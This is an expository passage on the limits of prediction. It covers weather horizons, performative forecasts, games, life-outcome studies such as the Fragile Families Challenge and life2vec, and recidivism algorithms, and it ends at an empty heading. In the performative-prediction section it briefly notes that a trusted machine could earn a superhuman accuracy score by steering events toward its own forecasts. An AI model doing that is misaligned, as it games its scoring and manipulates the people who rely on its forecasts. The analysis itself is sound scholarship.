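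Adjusting the starting state cut the forecast error at ten days by an average of 86% across 732 starting times, and by at least 77% in every case. In 61 cases, Vonich and Hakim fitted the starting state to 32 days of weather. Useful skill then lasted 27.5 days, and some skill was detectable at 33 days. The changes to the starting state were about as large as the normal uncertainty in weather measurements. Vonich and Hakim argue that if small errors swamped the large-scale weather within two weeks, no starting state could have kept a forecast on track for a month.

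But you can fit a starting point to an ending that nobody could have predicted. Suppose you start with a number between 0 and 1 and repeatedly double it, dropping any whole part, and write down "heads" whenever the number is at least a half and "tails" otherwise. For any record of 30 coin tosses, some starting number reproduces it, but you can only find that number after seeing the tosses.

The weather result is more constrained than this, because Vonich and Hakim adjusted only about 1.6% as many numbers as they had to match, although that percentage overstates the difficulty because neighbouring weather readings are strongly related. When they fitted only the first 14 days, errors after that grew at roughly the usual rate, and the advantage was gone by about day 30. That is what you'd expect if the fitting had simply given the forecast information from two weeks of later observations.

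Another objection is that AI weather models may not reproduce the rapid growth of tiny errors that causes the limit. Selz and Craig (2023), in *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, started the AI model Pangu-Weather from almost identical states and found that tiny errors grew far too slowly. Their later study tested six AI models on one starting date. Some showed no sign of a limit, while others, including GraphCast, showed one that came largely from numerical noise. In two models, that noise vanished when the researchers switched to a different kind of processor. Selz and Craig conclude that physics-based models are more trustworthy on this question, although those models also only approximate the atmosphere.

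Vonich and Hakim have since weakened part of their case. When they gave Pangu-Weather the starting states fitted to GraphCast, its errors fell by at most 21%. In *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (2026), they left the starting state alone and adjusted GraphCast instead. Errors fell by a similar amount, so a better fit can't establish whether the starting state or the model was at fault. They then allowed a change to the starting state only if it also helped Pangu-Weather, and the gap between the two models' improvements shrank from 64% to 10%. Some of the corrections therefore probably describe the real atmosphere, but nobody yet knows how to find them before the weather happens.

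Failing to reproduce the butterfly effect can help an AI model forecast. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes AI models trained on a toy atmosphere with 8 large, slow variables and 256 small, fast ones. Models trained only on the slow variables, sampled at wide intervals, forecast them well and showed no butterfly effect. Models trained on the full data reproduced something like the effect, but their forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse. The researchers think AI models learn the average influence of small motions without picking up the fast-growing errors those motions cause. The extra error in the full-data models is learning error, so it doesn't measure the limit on predictability.

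Hassanzadeh and colleagues also cite an old estimate that forecasting the weather from past records alone would take about 10³⁰ years of data. AI models now forecast it with about 40 years of data, and beat the best physics-based models on many common measures. The estimate assumed that a forecaster would search the records for a past day that closely matched today, which neural networks don't do.

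Estimates of how far ahead weather could ever be predicted also vary widely. Physics World's *How far ahead can we predict the weather?* describes a calculation by Wei Zhang and Zoltan Toth, who assume that sunlight continually adds quantum randomness to the atmosphere. They put the outer limit at about 129 days, the time sunlight takes to replace all the atmosphere's energy. Their argument is conceptual, and they assume rather than show that information survives until all the old energy is gone.

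The forecast horizon would limit any predictor, whether it is two weeks or four months. Even with this limit, weather prediction has been a superhuman task for decades, because a forecaster without a computer can do little beyond the next day or two.

### Forecasts that change what they forecast

If a man asks a forecaster every morning whether he will drink tea or coffee, and then drinks whichever one the forecaster didn't name, no amount of intelligence will let the forecaster announce the right answer. The forecaster might still know the answer, and could write it in a sealed envelope while announcing the opposite. If the forecaster may announce probabilities instead, the best it can do is give each drink about 50%. This limit applies to every forecaster who has to speak first, and humans already reach it.

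The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that a similar problem made economic forecasting impossible, since people who read a forecast may act on it and so make it wrong. *Performative Prediction* (2023), a survey by Moritz Hardt and Celestine Mendler-Dünner, describes two replies from 1954. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani considered price forecasts, and Herbert Simon considered elections, where a forecast may draw voters towards the leader or the underdog. Both papers showed that forecasters can take a forecast's own effect into account.

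Suppose a candidate would win 60% of the vote if nobody published a forecast, but she loses 0.4 points for every point a published forecast puts her above 50%, because her supporters stop bothering to vote. If a pollster publishes 60%, she will get 56%. The pollster can still be right by publishing 57.1%, because a forecast 7.1 points above 50% reduces her vote by about 2.9 points.

A correct forecast exists whenever reactions are continuous, meaning that a small enough change in the forecast never produces a jump in the result. Let R(p) be the share of the vote she gets after a published forecast of p. The difference R(p) − p can't be negative at p = 0, because nobody gets less than 0% of the vote, or positive at p = 1, because nobody gets more than 100%. Since the difference is continuous, it must equal zero at some p, called a fixed point, where the forecast equals the result.

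The tea drinker has no fixed point because his behaviour jumps from one drink to the other. *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023) cites critics who think real reactions are so rarely continuous that the theorem hardly ever applies. They are right about a single general who reads a forecast of his own next move, but their claim seems too strong for elections. Although each voter may switch abruptly, a million voters switch at different points, so their combined response is a fairly smooth curve.

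The theorem also doesn't show where the fixed point is. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) gives a method that learns from repeated rounds of forecasting and observing the outcomes. It works even if reactions change abruptly as the forecast changes, as long as the forecaster can randomise. With the tea drinker, a forecaster could choose at random each morning between a 49% and a 51% chance of tea. He drinks tea after hearing 49% and coffee after hearing 51%, so the forecasts match the outcomes on average but are useless as a guide to any particular morning.

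Perdomo shows that perfectly calibrated forecasts may explain none of the variation in outcomes. Suppose a bank's customers believe whatever a famous analyst says about it, so the bank fails with exactly the probability she announces. If she says 50%, she is calibrated, but her squared error is 0.25, no better than guessing. If she instead says 0%, the customers stay calm, the bank survives and her error is zero.

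Perdomo and three colleagues introduced the terms for this in 2020, in a framework they called performative prediction. The 50% forecast is "performatively stable" because no other forecast would have scored better on the outcomes that the 50% forecast produced. The 0% forecast is "performatively optimal" because it has the lowest error when each forecast is scored on the outcomes it would itself produce. So a machine that people trust could achieve a superhuman Brier score partly by steering events towards its forecasts.

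### What nobody can know yet

Karl Popper gave a different argument in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), concluding that nobody can predict the future course of human history. The growth of knowledge strongly influences history, and nobody can predict today, by scientific methods, what they will discover only tomorrow, because a person who could state the discovery would already have made it. Popper meant this to cover calculating machines as well as human scientists.

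The argument is sound for predicting the content of one's own discoveries, but it leaves many other predictions possible. An astronomer can predict that a new telescope will settle a question without knowing what the answer will be. Next month's election result may not depend on any discovery. Most importantly for superhuman AI, one predictor can know what another will find out, as a teacher knows what her pupils will learn next term. If a machine did science faster than people, it could know today what they would otherwise discover in 2060. Popper's limit would then apply to the machine's own next discoveries, which would be far beyond what humans knew.

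### Randomness on purpose

In matching pennies, two players each secretly turn a coin to heads or tails. One wins if the coins match and the other wins if they differ. Suppose your opponent really does choose at random, with equal chances. If you play heads with probability q, you match with probability

$$\tfrac{1}{2}q + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-q) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

whatever q is. Nobody can win more than half the time in the long run, and nobody has to be clever to win half. A person who tosses the coin instead of choosing a side can therefore hold a superintelligence to a draw, as long as it can't see or predict the toss.

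People who choose in their heads do worse, because they tend to avoid long runs and repeat favourite patterns. In the 1950s David Hagelbarger, an engineer at Bell Labs, built a machine to detect such habits, and it won about 53% of nearly 10,000 rounds. For the invented coin tosses that Fudenberg and colleagues studied, no prediction from a person's previous tosses would be right more than about 58% of the time. Even such a small advantage becomes decisive over a thousand rounds. To exploit these habits, a machine has to depart from random play, which could let a cunning opponent exploit it in turn.

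Poker has the same structure, but the safe strategy is much harder to find. In 2015, researchers at the University of Alberta published a strategy for a simple two-player version that was so close to unbeatable that a lifetime of play wouldn't be enough to show that it could be beaten. No human could carry it out from memory. Both games limit the average result a player can guarantee against any opponent, but humans can reach that limit only in the game where flipping a coin is enough.

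### Perfect play

In games without chance, the room for superhuman play also depends on how hard the game is. Competent adults already play noughts and crosses perfectly. Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues proved in 2007 that draughts ends in a draw if both sides play perfectly. The champion Marion Tinsley had come close to perfect play, losing fewer than ten games in more than 40 years, so a perfect machine could improve on him only slightly. In chess, where nobody has calculated perfect play, machines beat the best humans easily.

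Perfect play in noughts and crosses guarantees only that you never lose. Opening in a corner and opening in the centre both lead to a draw against an expert, but the corner is better against a beginner who replies at random. Seven of the eight possible replies to a corner opening are losing, compared with four for the centre. A machine that knew which mistakes children make could beat children more often than most adults do, so superhuman performance in this game is impossible only against competent opponents.

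### Questions no procedure can settle

Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no computer program can correctly determine, for every program, whether that program will eventually stop or run forever. Suppose such a program existed. Then somebody could write a second program that used the first to predict whether it would itself stop, and then did the opposite. The prediction would be wrong, so the first program cannot exist.

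This limit also applies to people if a computer could in principle imitate human reasoning. The philosopher J. R. Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose have argued that no computer could. They start from Kurt Gödel's theorem that any consistent set of rules rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statement unprovable, and say that human mathematicians can see that this statement is true. If they were right, there would be a task at which people could always beat any given machine. But you can see that the statement is true only if you know that the rules are consistent. Nobody knows that about rules as complicated as those of a mind or a large AI system, and human mathematicians contradict themselves fairly often.

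Turing's theorem rules out a method that works in every case, but it still allows much better performance on particular cases. By 1983, researchers had settled which of the simplest possible computers with four internal states ever stop. An online collaboration did the same for five states in 2024. A better reasoner could settle more cases, but never all of them.

Computational hardness is a similar limit. A computer could eventually solve some problems, but only after an impractical number of steps. Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved in 1981 that the time needed to play perfect chess grows exponentially with the size of the board. Their proof applies to people as well as computers, but it doesn't establish how hard chess is on the ordinary board. Chess programs became superhuman without playing perfectly, because they only had to play better than people.

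| Limit | What it binds | Human headroom |
|---|---|---|
| Finite weather horizon, if there is one | Any forecast whose starting state contains an error | Large, and computers already use much of it |
| A contrarian who hears the forecast | Any forecast announced in advance | None |
| A crowd that reacts smoothly to forecasts | Only forecasters who ignore or misjudge the reaction | Some, since people can misjudge it |
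| Popper's argument | Each predictor's knowledge of its own future discoveries | Large for a machine that does science faster |
| An opponent who truly randomises | Every player | None |
| An opponent who tries to randomise in their head | Every player, but above 50% | A few percentage points per round |
| Perfect play | Every player | None in noughts and crosses against competent adults, little in draughts, large in chess |
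| Undecidability | Every program, and people if a computer could imitate their reasoning | Large on particular cases |
| Computational hardness | Every method of calculation | Large wherever imperfect answers are useful |

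## Predicting how individual lives turn out

In 2017 a group of sociologists held a contest, the Fragile Families Challenge, to study how well anyone could predict a child's school grades, a question that proofs like Turing's don't help answer. The winning predictions were so poor that researchers have been trying to explain or beat them ever since.

### The Fragile Families Challenge

The contest used a study that has followed children born in large American cities around 2000, many of them to unmarried parents. Interviewers spoke to the parents at the child's birth and again when the child was one, three, five and nine. Over time they also questioned teachers and the children, and visited homes to give vocabulary tests, weigh the children and note the state of the neighbourhood. By the time the children were nine, the study had 12,942 variables for each of 4,242 families.

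The study's staff had interviewed the families again when the children were 15 but had not yet released the answers, as Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020) explain in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*. The organisers took advantage of this delay and picked six outcomes from the interview: the child's grades and grit (perseverance), the family's material hardship, eviction from the home, and whether the child's main carer had lost a job or taken job training.

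Contestants received these outcomes for half of the families and had to predict them for the rest. A leaderboard ranked entries during the contest using some of the withheld families, but the final scores came from other withheld families, so it was hard to win by tuning a model to the leaderboard. In all, 160 teams submitted valid predictions, many using machine learning. *The unpredictability of life outcomes* (Salganik and Edin, 2024) lists the best score for each outcome. The last column below converts each score into the reduction in typical error compared with predicting the average for everyone.

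| Outcome at age 15 | Best R² | Reduction in typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Material hardship | 0.23 | 12% |
| Grades | 0.19 | 10% |
| Grit | 0.06 | 3% |
| Eviction | 0.05 | 3% |
| Job training | 0.05 | 3% |
| Job loss | 0.03 | 2% |

The organisers also built a much simpler model for comparison, using four variables chosen by an expert: the mother's race or ethnicity, her marital status and education at the child's birth, and the outcome, or a similar measure, at age nine. This ordinary regression did only slightly worse than the best entry and beat many of the others. The other 12,938 variables and the machine learning added very little accuracy.

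The entries also resembled one another. Even the two most different sets of predictions were closer to each other than the best set was to the truth, and combining entries barely improved accuracy. For each outcome, the size of an error depended strongly on the family and only weakly on the team's method. Garip asks in *What failure to predict life outcomes can teach us* whether surveys miss something essential about some families.

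Some families may be harder to predict than others, but every model would make its largest errors on the same families even if all families were equally unpredictable. Suppose 6 families in 100 face eviction, and every model gives every family a 6% chance. Each model will have a squared error of 0.88 for the evicted families and less than 0.004 for the others, even if the two groups differ only in luck. The hardest cases in the Challenge did tend to be those furthest from the average, such as children with unusually high or low grades.

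### Interviews with forty families

To find out what the models had missed, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024) interviewed 73 people in 40 of the families for *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*. Using the contest's best predictions of grades, they chose many children who had done much better or much worse than predicted, and some whose grades were close to the prediction. The main interviewer didn't know which kind of child each one was.

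Grades run from 1 to 4. The table's last column sorts four of the cases by what predicting them at age nine would have required.

| Child | Predicted | Actual | What the family described | Cause of the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bella | 3.06 | 1.50 | Her father died unexpectedly and her mother became depressed | Noise |
| Charles | 3.15 | 1.75 | He took online classes in the basement that term and played video games | Noise |
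| Lola | 3.04 | 3.75 | A neighbour got her ready for school, and her grandparents later took her in | Missing data |
| Hennessey | 2.71 | 1.25 | She fought with her mother, who sometimes threw her out | Missing data |

Lundberg and colleagues count all four as irreducible error, because no method could have recovered these facts from the survey. But a better survey would have helped with only two of them. When Lola was small, interviewers could have asked about her neighbour. They did ask Hennessey, at nine, how close she felt to her mother, and she chose "not very close", the lowest of four options, which grouped her with children whose relationship with their mother was merely cool.

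Bella's and Charles's troubles began after researchers had collected the last predictors. These troubles count as noise for a prediction made at age nine, but not for one made at 14, when someone could have known that Bella's father had died.

Charles's case also shows that predictability depends on which outcome is measured. The survey happened to record his one bad term. His mother then banned the basement, and he says he got As in all his other years. An average over several years would probably have been easier to predict. Cantrell and colleagues studied 484 outcomes from the same children and found a median R² of 0.06 for measures that combined several answers, compared with 0.02 for the rest.

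Interviews can't reveal learning error, so Lundberg and colleagues use arithmetic to argue that it exists. If an expert cut the 12,942 variables to 1,000 and allowed them to interact only in pairs, a model would still have to estimate 500,500 quantities from 2,121 families. This is a good reason to expect some learning error, but we can't use it to work out how much.

The stories are weaker evidence than they seem, because it is easy to find a cause for bad grades in hindsight, and some children lose a father and keep doing well at school. To learn how much knowing about a father's death improves a prediction, researchers would have to compare many bereaved children with similar children whose fathers lived. It is more telling that the team found no short list of extra questions that would have greatly improved the predictions. One boy had a landlord who built a gym in the basement for him,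 and another had a wealthy family in a different state as mentors. A questionnaire would have to be very long to cover every stroke of luck like these.

### Height, income and other easier outcomes

The Challenge covered only six outcomes, and some others are far more predictable. In the larger study by Cantrell and colleagues, the best models reached an R² of 0.63 for whether a child's biological parents were married to each other when the child was 15, 0.62 for the child's height and 0.53 for household income. For 31% of the 484 outcomes, the models did no better than predicting the average.

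The outcomes that were easiest to predict seem to be mostly things that change slowly. A regression that predicted height from the child's sex alone had an R² of 0.33. Adding the child's height for their age at nine raised it to 0.62, level with the best of thousands of models. A single earlier variable predicted income as well as the best model did. The median R² was 0.11 for outcomes that concerned only a parent and 0.02 for those that concerned only the teenager. Parents may have been more predictable partly because interviewers had often asked them the same question before, but they were still more predictable on new questions.

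So a model that predicts income well isn't necessarily better than one that predicts eviction badly. A fair test of whether richer data raise the limit on predictive accuracy would change the data and keep the outcome the same, but the most famous study to claim such an improvement changed both.

### Deaths in Denmark

Four thousand families is a small sample for machine learning, as Garip also points out, and interviews years apart miss most of what happens in between. *Using Sequences of Life-events to Predict Human Lives* (Savcisens, Eliassi-Rad and colleagues, 2023) used Danish government registers, which cover about six million people and record their jobs, pay, addresses, hospital visits and diagnoses by date.

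Their model, life2vec, is a transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots. The researchers turned each person's records from 2008 to 2015 into a sequence of events and trained the model to fill in hidden events, much as a language model learns to fill in missing words. They then trained it to predict who would die in the next four years. They concluded that, with data this detailed, "accurate individual predictions are indeed possible", contrary to the impression the Challenge left.

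Scientific American's *Can this AI Tool Predict Your Death?* reported that the model was more than 78% accurate for people aged 35 to 65. Matthew Salganik, who led the Challenge, noted in the article that few people of that age die in any given year, so predicting that everyone will survive is already quite accurate. Whether 78% is impressive therefore depends on what share of the people in the test died.

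Accounts of the test differ. According to The Millennial Source's *Can AI predict when you'll die?* (2023), half of the people in it had died, which would make 78% much better than guessing. According to the supplement to the published version of the study, *Using sequences of life-events to predict human lives* (2023), the researchers balanced deaths and survivals in the training data but tested the model on a "semi-random subsample" of 100,000 people. The supplement also reports balanced accuracy instead of ordinary accuracy. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of deaths and the share of survivals that the model predicts correctly. Predicting that everyone will live scores 50% on this measure, however rare death is.

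The model's other main score also suggests that far fewer than half of the test group died. The Matthews correlation is the ordinary correlation between yes-or-no predictions and what happened. If a fraction d of the group dies and the model flags a fraction f, then

$$\text{correlation} = (\text{share of deaths caught} - \text{share of survivors flagged}) \times \sqrt{\frac{d(1-d)}{f(1-f)}}$$

With a balanced accuracy of 78%, the bracket equals 2 × 0.78 − 1, or 0.56. If half the group had died, the square root would be at least 1, so the correlation would be at least 0.56, but Savcisens and colleagues report a correlation of 0.41.

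Suppose instead that 2% of the group died. The two scores are then consistent if life2vec correctly predicted about 59% of the deaths and wrongly flagged just under 3% of the survivors. Nearly a third of the people it flagged would have died. Its ordinary accuracy would be about 96.5%, lower than the 98% for predicting that everyone lives, but its predictions would be much more useful. This is only a rough reconstruction, because the 2% is a guess and the two scores come from versions of the study that covered different age groups.

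The Matthews correlation also allows a rough comparison with the Challenge. Squaring life2vec's correlation of 0.41 gives 0.17, the share of the variation in deaths that its yes-or-no predictions could account for. The Challenge's best model for grades accounted for 0.19 of the variation in grades. The probabilities behind life2vec's predictions would probably account for more than 0.17, but the results look much closer than Savcisens and colleagues suggest.

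Life2vec did make good use of its data, beating life tables, logistic regression and older neural networks by 11%. But it caught fewer of the deaths that came later in the four years, and some deaths looked very unlikely from the records. Of five people who died despite a low predicted risk, two had accidents, one had brain cancer, one had cervical cancer and one had a heart attack.

### Why death and disease are hard to compare with grades

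Other studies that predict death cover very different groups. *Deep learning-based prediction of one-year mortality in Finland* covers 5.4 million people, about 1% of whom died within the year. In a whole population, age alone separates people at high risk of dying from people at almost no risk.

Suppose 80% of a population is young, with a 0.1% chance of dying within a year, and 20% is old, with a 4.6% chance. A model that knows only who is old has an AUC of 0.86, which sounds excellent. Its R² is only 0.03, the same as the median in the study of American teenagers, because nearly everyone survives the year, even among the old. A reader who compared the model's AUC with the Challenge's scores would conclude that death is far more predictable than grades, while one who compared its R² would conclude that death is less predictable.

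It is safer to compare results that are both reported as R². *Structured Inequality, Uncertain Lifespans* cites a study of an ageing group in Sonoma County, California, that reached an R² of 0.20 for death within five years using age, smoking, physical activity and self-rated health. The Challenge's winner did about as well on grades with thousands of variables. It is hard to say how much of the study's success with so few variables is due to death being easier to predict, and how much to the wide spread of risks in the group.

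The time between the data and the outcome also differs. *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers* describes a model that used the records of 1.93 million Danes aged 50 to 80, up to the start of 2016, to predict their diagnoses during 2017. Contestants in the Challenge had to predict across six years, which leaves much more time for events such as a parent's death to change the outcome.

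### Births in the Netherlands

PreFer, a Dutch contest to predict births, offers a better test of life2vec's approach because different methods had to predict the same outcome from the same registers. Sivak and colleagues report that a version of life2vec did slightly worse than the winning decision trees. The advantage it had shown in Denmark did not carry over. The result doesn't show whether life2vec would have done better with the kind of data it had in Denmark, because PreFer's organisers left out medical treatments and prescriptions for privacy reasons.

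The winning register model identified 64% of the people who had a child, but only 55% of the people it predicted would have a child did. Sivak and colleagues note that its F1 score was three times that of a simple regression on facts such as age, partnership and existing children, which scored 0.19. In the Challenge, a simple regression had almost tied with the winner, so the larger gap here might suggest that register data made a big difference.

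But much of that difference may come from the scoring. About 15% of the people in the registers had a child, so predicting a birth for everyone would have given an F1 of 0.26. The simple regression did worse than that because it predicted a birth only when the probability passed 50%, which rarely happens for an event this uncommon. Contestants could choose a lower threshold, and several did so to raise their F1. With a lower threshold, the simple model would probably have come closer to the winner.

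Adding more people to the data improved predictions less than asking better questions. When the organisers retrained the winning register model on a sample as small as the survey's, its F1 fell from 0.59 to 0.50, a real but modest loss for giving up nearly all of 4 million records. The survey had asked people whether they wanted a child. When the organisers ran the best survey model and the best register model on the same group of people, the survey model's squared error was 0.03 lower.

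### Life histories written as text

Another way to reduce learning error is to start with a model that already contains general knowledge about how lives go. In *LifeSentence*, Liu, Xi and colleagues (2026) wrote out the lives of about 65,000 people from a long-running German survey as plain-language lists of events, such as finishing school at 18, starting an apprenticeship and marrying at 26. They then trained an existing language model on these histories. To test it, they cut each history off at a random point and had the model predict the next event and the person's age when it happened.

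| Model | Right event | Right event and right age |
|---|---|---|
| LifeSentence | 61.6% | 35.3% |
| Decision trees (XGBoost) | 58.2% | 15.0% |
| Logistic regression | 52.9% | 8.6% |

Most of the improvement was in timing. When LifeSentence named the right event, it also got the age right 57% of the time, compared with 26% for the decision trees. Both had the same facts about each person, so the decision trees must have made large learning errors about timing. The language model's advantage came from knowledge it had beyond those facts. For example, it didn't need the German data to learn that apprenticeships lead to vocational certificates.

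LifeSentence was also better at predicting deaths. When death was the next event, it predicted the death 29.8% of the time, compared with 10.3% for the decision trees. When it missed a death, it nearly always predicted a diagnosis instead.

These questions are easier than the Challenge's. Some next events are almost automatic, such as the end of military service after its start. The test also included only people who had a next event. When Liu and colleagues had LifeSentence predict the date of a particular future event, it was wrong by 4.2 years on average. Some of the models it was compared with may have been weak, since a transformer trained from scratch did worse than logistic regression.

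In PreFer, a language model trained on life histories written as text did no better than life2vec. One possible reason is that general knowledge helps most when there are few cases to learn from. With 4 million people in the registers, decision trees may already have found most of the patterns a language model would bring. The outcomes also differ, so this is only a guess. *Using Text-Based Life Trajectories from Swedish Register Data to Predict Residential Mobility* (2025) reports that the same approach worked for predicting when people would move house and helped with inconsistent codes in old records. Handling those codes may be its main benefit for large registers.

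Cantrell and colleagues left language models out of their study because few people yet use them to make predictions about individuals. Newer methods might therefore raise some of the 484 scores, particularly as the study's models learned from only about 2,000 families.

### The missing human forecasters

None of these studies had people predict the same outcomes as the models from the same information. The expert in the Challenge only chose four variables for a regression, which produced the predictions. The studies of life2vec and LifeSentence compared them with other models. Insurers use life tables, which life2vec beat, but these tables contain far less information about each person than the Danish registers do.

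The results are therefore good evidence that accuracy has a low ceiling for certain outcomes and data, but they can't show that AI fails to beat people. Dawes's comparisons of formulas with human judges suggest that teachers who read the Challenge's files would have predicted grades less accurately than the winning model, though the students in his comparisons were older and the judges had different information.

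Someone who knows a child personally might predict how the child's life turns out better than any model that has only survey data. But people close to a child can also miss a lot. Hennessey told her interviewers that she had been crying at school over her mother, and that the staff "had no idea what was wrong with me".

The closest thing to a human forecast in any of these studies is the Dutch survey's question about whether and when people intended to have a child. Only 38% of the entries beat a regression on that answer alone, but the best did so by a clear margin. This suggests a machine can improve on what people say about their own future, at least when it is given their answer.

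The comparison isn't quite fair to the people, though. The regression again used a fixed 50% threshold, and the test group was small. More importantly, what people intend can differ from what they expect to happen. A woman who has been trying to conceive for five years may still intend to have a baby while privately thinking it unlikely. Others change their minds or are surprised. Of 337 partnered women who said they didn't expect another child, 12 had one within three years. Asking people for the probability that they will have a child would be a better test, and adding the question to the next survey would cost little.

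Salganik and colleagues recommend that policymakers compare complex models with simple ones or with experts before using them in areas such as child protection and criminal justice. For the outcomes in the Challenge, they compared complex models only with a simple one.

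## Predicting who will reoffend

The studies of children's grades and Danish deaths had no human forecasters, but researchers have often asked people to predict crime. American courts use risk scores to help decide who waits for trial in jail, how long a sentence should be and who gets parole. The main argument for the scores is that they predict reoffending better than judges do. In 2018 a student's undergraduate thesis cast doubt on that argument, and the dispute that followed produced unusually direct evidence about how well people predict reoffending compared with formulas.

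### Volunteers against COMPAS

The thesis tested COMPAS, a widely used commercial program. After their arrest, defendants answer 137 questions, such as how many of their friends take illegal drugs, and the program gives each defendant a risk score from 1 to 10, as *Understanding risk with FOTRES?* explains. The company that owns COMPAS keeps the formula secret.

Dressel and Farid (2018), in *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, selected 1,000 defendants from Broward County, Florida, whose COMPAS scores and later arrests were public. They paid 400 people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk website to read short descriptions of 50 defendants each and predict whether the person described would commit another crime within two years. The descriptions gave seven facts, listed in Popular Science's *Courts use algorithms to help determine sentencing*: sex, age, the charge, how serious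 it was, and three counts of earlier offences. After every answer, participants learned whether they were right.

| Predictor | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Answering "no" every time | 52% |
| Volunteers, on average | 62% |
| COMPAS | 65% |
| A formula using only age and number of previous convictions | 67% |

When the researchers pooled the volunteers' answers, the group did slightly better than COMPAS. Farid said that COMPAS had hit a ceiling, according to Route Fifty's *A Popular Algorithm Is No Better at Predicting Crimes Than Random People* (2018). A team at Duke University had already matched COMPAS with a few rules about age, sex and previous convictions.

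Volunteers with no training predicted almost as well as COMPAS, but this doesn't show that they were near the ceiling, because COMPAS's score is only a lower bound on it. *In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning for Criminal Recidivism* (2020) used data from Florida and Kentucky, and found that several simple, readable models predicted better than COMPAS and as well as complex ones.

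### Taking away the help

In *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020) suspected that the experiment had also made the task unusually easy for people. They repeated it with 645 new volunteers, who gave probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers and earned more money for better Brier scores. They got nearly the original result with the original cases and instant feedback, then changed the conditions.

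In one version, volunteers predicted arrests for violent crime, which are much rarer than arrests in general. Some volunteers in each version got no feedback.

| Outcome in Broward County | How often it happened | People with feedback | People without feedback | COMPAS | New formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any new arrest | 48% | 64% | 62% | 65% | 68% |
| Arrest for violent crime | 11% | 83% | 60% | 89% | 89% |

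Removing the feedback hardly changed people's accuracy when about half of the defendants were arrested again, but lowered it by 23 percentage points when only 11% were. Lin and colleagues had repeatedly told every volunteer the 11% figure, yet those without feedback still expected far too much violence. With 60% accuracy, they must have wrongly flagged at least a third of the defendants who had no violent arrest. Feedback helped mainly by teaching people to predict violence less often. Judges seldom get such feedback, because they may never find out what happened to the people they released.

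Anyone who answered "no" every time would have matched the machines' 89%, so this measure gives no evidence that COMPAS or the new formula can tell violent defendants from the rest. Most of the 29-point gap between people and machines comes from people's poor calibration. Narayanan and Kapoor are inclined to partly excuse this in human forecasters, and a court could fix much of it by reminding people how rare violent arrests are.

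The third change gives better evidence of a difference in skill. Lin and colleagues studied two more groups of offenders, whom officials had assessed with a checklist called the LSI-R. They gave some volunteers ten risk factors covering matters such as work, schooling and drinking. The extra facts barely improved people's predictions but did improve the formula's ranking of who was riskier.

The difference was clearest among 1,954 people on probation, of whom 9% went back to prison. Suppose officials can closely supervise only half of them and want that half to include as many future prisoners as possible. A half chosen at random would include 50% of those who went back, compared with 58% using the volunteers' judgments, 74% using the LSI-R and 80% using the new formula. In the other group, where 29% of people were arrested again, the last three figures were 57%, 62% and 66%.

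When the volunteers saw only a few facts, they generally ranked defendants about as well as the formula did. Dressel and Farid had in effect given them a checklist of the strongest predictors, so they had little to weigh and no distractions. About half of the defendants were arrested again, which also hid people's tendency to overestimate risk.

Dressel and Farid objected to the conclusion about feedback. In Scientific American's *Will Past Criminals Reoffend?*, Farid says that judges and parole boards learn a great deal about people over the years, even if nobody scores their predictions. That is a fair criticism of any experiment with untrained volunteers. But earlier comparisons of formulas with experts give little reason to expect that experience would make people as accurate as the formulas. The volunteers also had an easier task than judges in one respect, because they read only relevant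 facts, while a judge has to pick the useful facts out of police reports, victims' statements and lawyers' arguments.

### New York's bail judges

Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, studied New York City judges deciding whether defendants go home or wait in jail after an arrest. State law told judges to consider only the risk that the defendant would fail to return to court. The researchers trained an algorithm to predict that risk on more than half a million cases from 2008 to 2013. Their main results are about missed court dates, which they call "crime" for convenience.

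The judges released about three quarters of defendants, including almost half of the 1% the algorithm rated riskiest. Of the defendants released from that 1%, 56% missed court.

That apparent evidence against the judges leaves out the defendants they jailed, because nobody knows whether those people would have come back to court. The judges may have had good reasons that the records don't show for releasing some high-risk defendants and jailing others who looked the same on paper.

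Kleinberg and colleagues got around much of this problem by comparing lenient and strict judges, who see similar defendants because courts assign cases more or less by chance. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants and a strict judge releases 80. The algorithm selects for jail the 10 defendants it rates riskiest among the lenient judge's 90, whose outcomes are all known. The remaining 80 can then be compared with the strict judge's 80 without guessing what any jailed defendant would have done if released.

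The algorithm's additional jailings prevented more missed court dates than the strict judges'. Strict judges jailed extra defendants across the whole range of predicted risk, including some whom the algorithm rated quite safe, rather than just the next-riskiest people.

This method can only test the effect of jailing more people, so it can't show what would happen if the algorithm made every decision. To estimate that, the researchers assumed that jailed defendants would have behaved like released ones with similar records. In one simulation, the algorithm reduced crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people. It could instead jail up to 41.9% fewer people with no increase in crime.

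### A large gain from a modest score

The algorithm's AUC was only about 0.71, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. A made-up example shows how such a weak predictor could still do so much better than judges.

Suppose there are 1,000 defendants in four groups of 250, and room to jail 250 of them. The judges notice risk but often misjudge it. The algorithm's only input is which group each person belongs to.

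| Chance of missing court | Jailed by judges | Jailed by algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| 6% | 50 | 0 |
| 13% | 50 | 0 |
| 22% | 50 | 0 |
| 39% | 100 | 250 |

The algorithm has an AUC of 0.71 and an R² of only about 0.10. But when 250 people are jailed, about 141 released defendants miss court under the judges' decisions and about 103 under the algorithm's, a 27% reduction. If the court preferred to keep the number who miss court at 141, it could use the algorithm to jail 153 people instead of 250, or 39% fewer.

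The gain comes from jailing people from the riskiest group in place of people from the safest, which prevents one missed court date for every three swaps, on average. If the judges had already jailed only people from the riskiest group, an algorithm with the same AUC would have produced no gain.

### Were the judges really worse?

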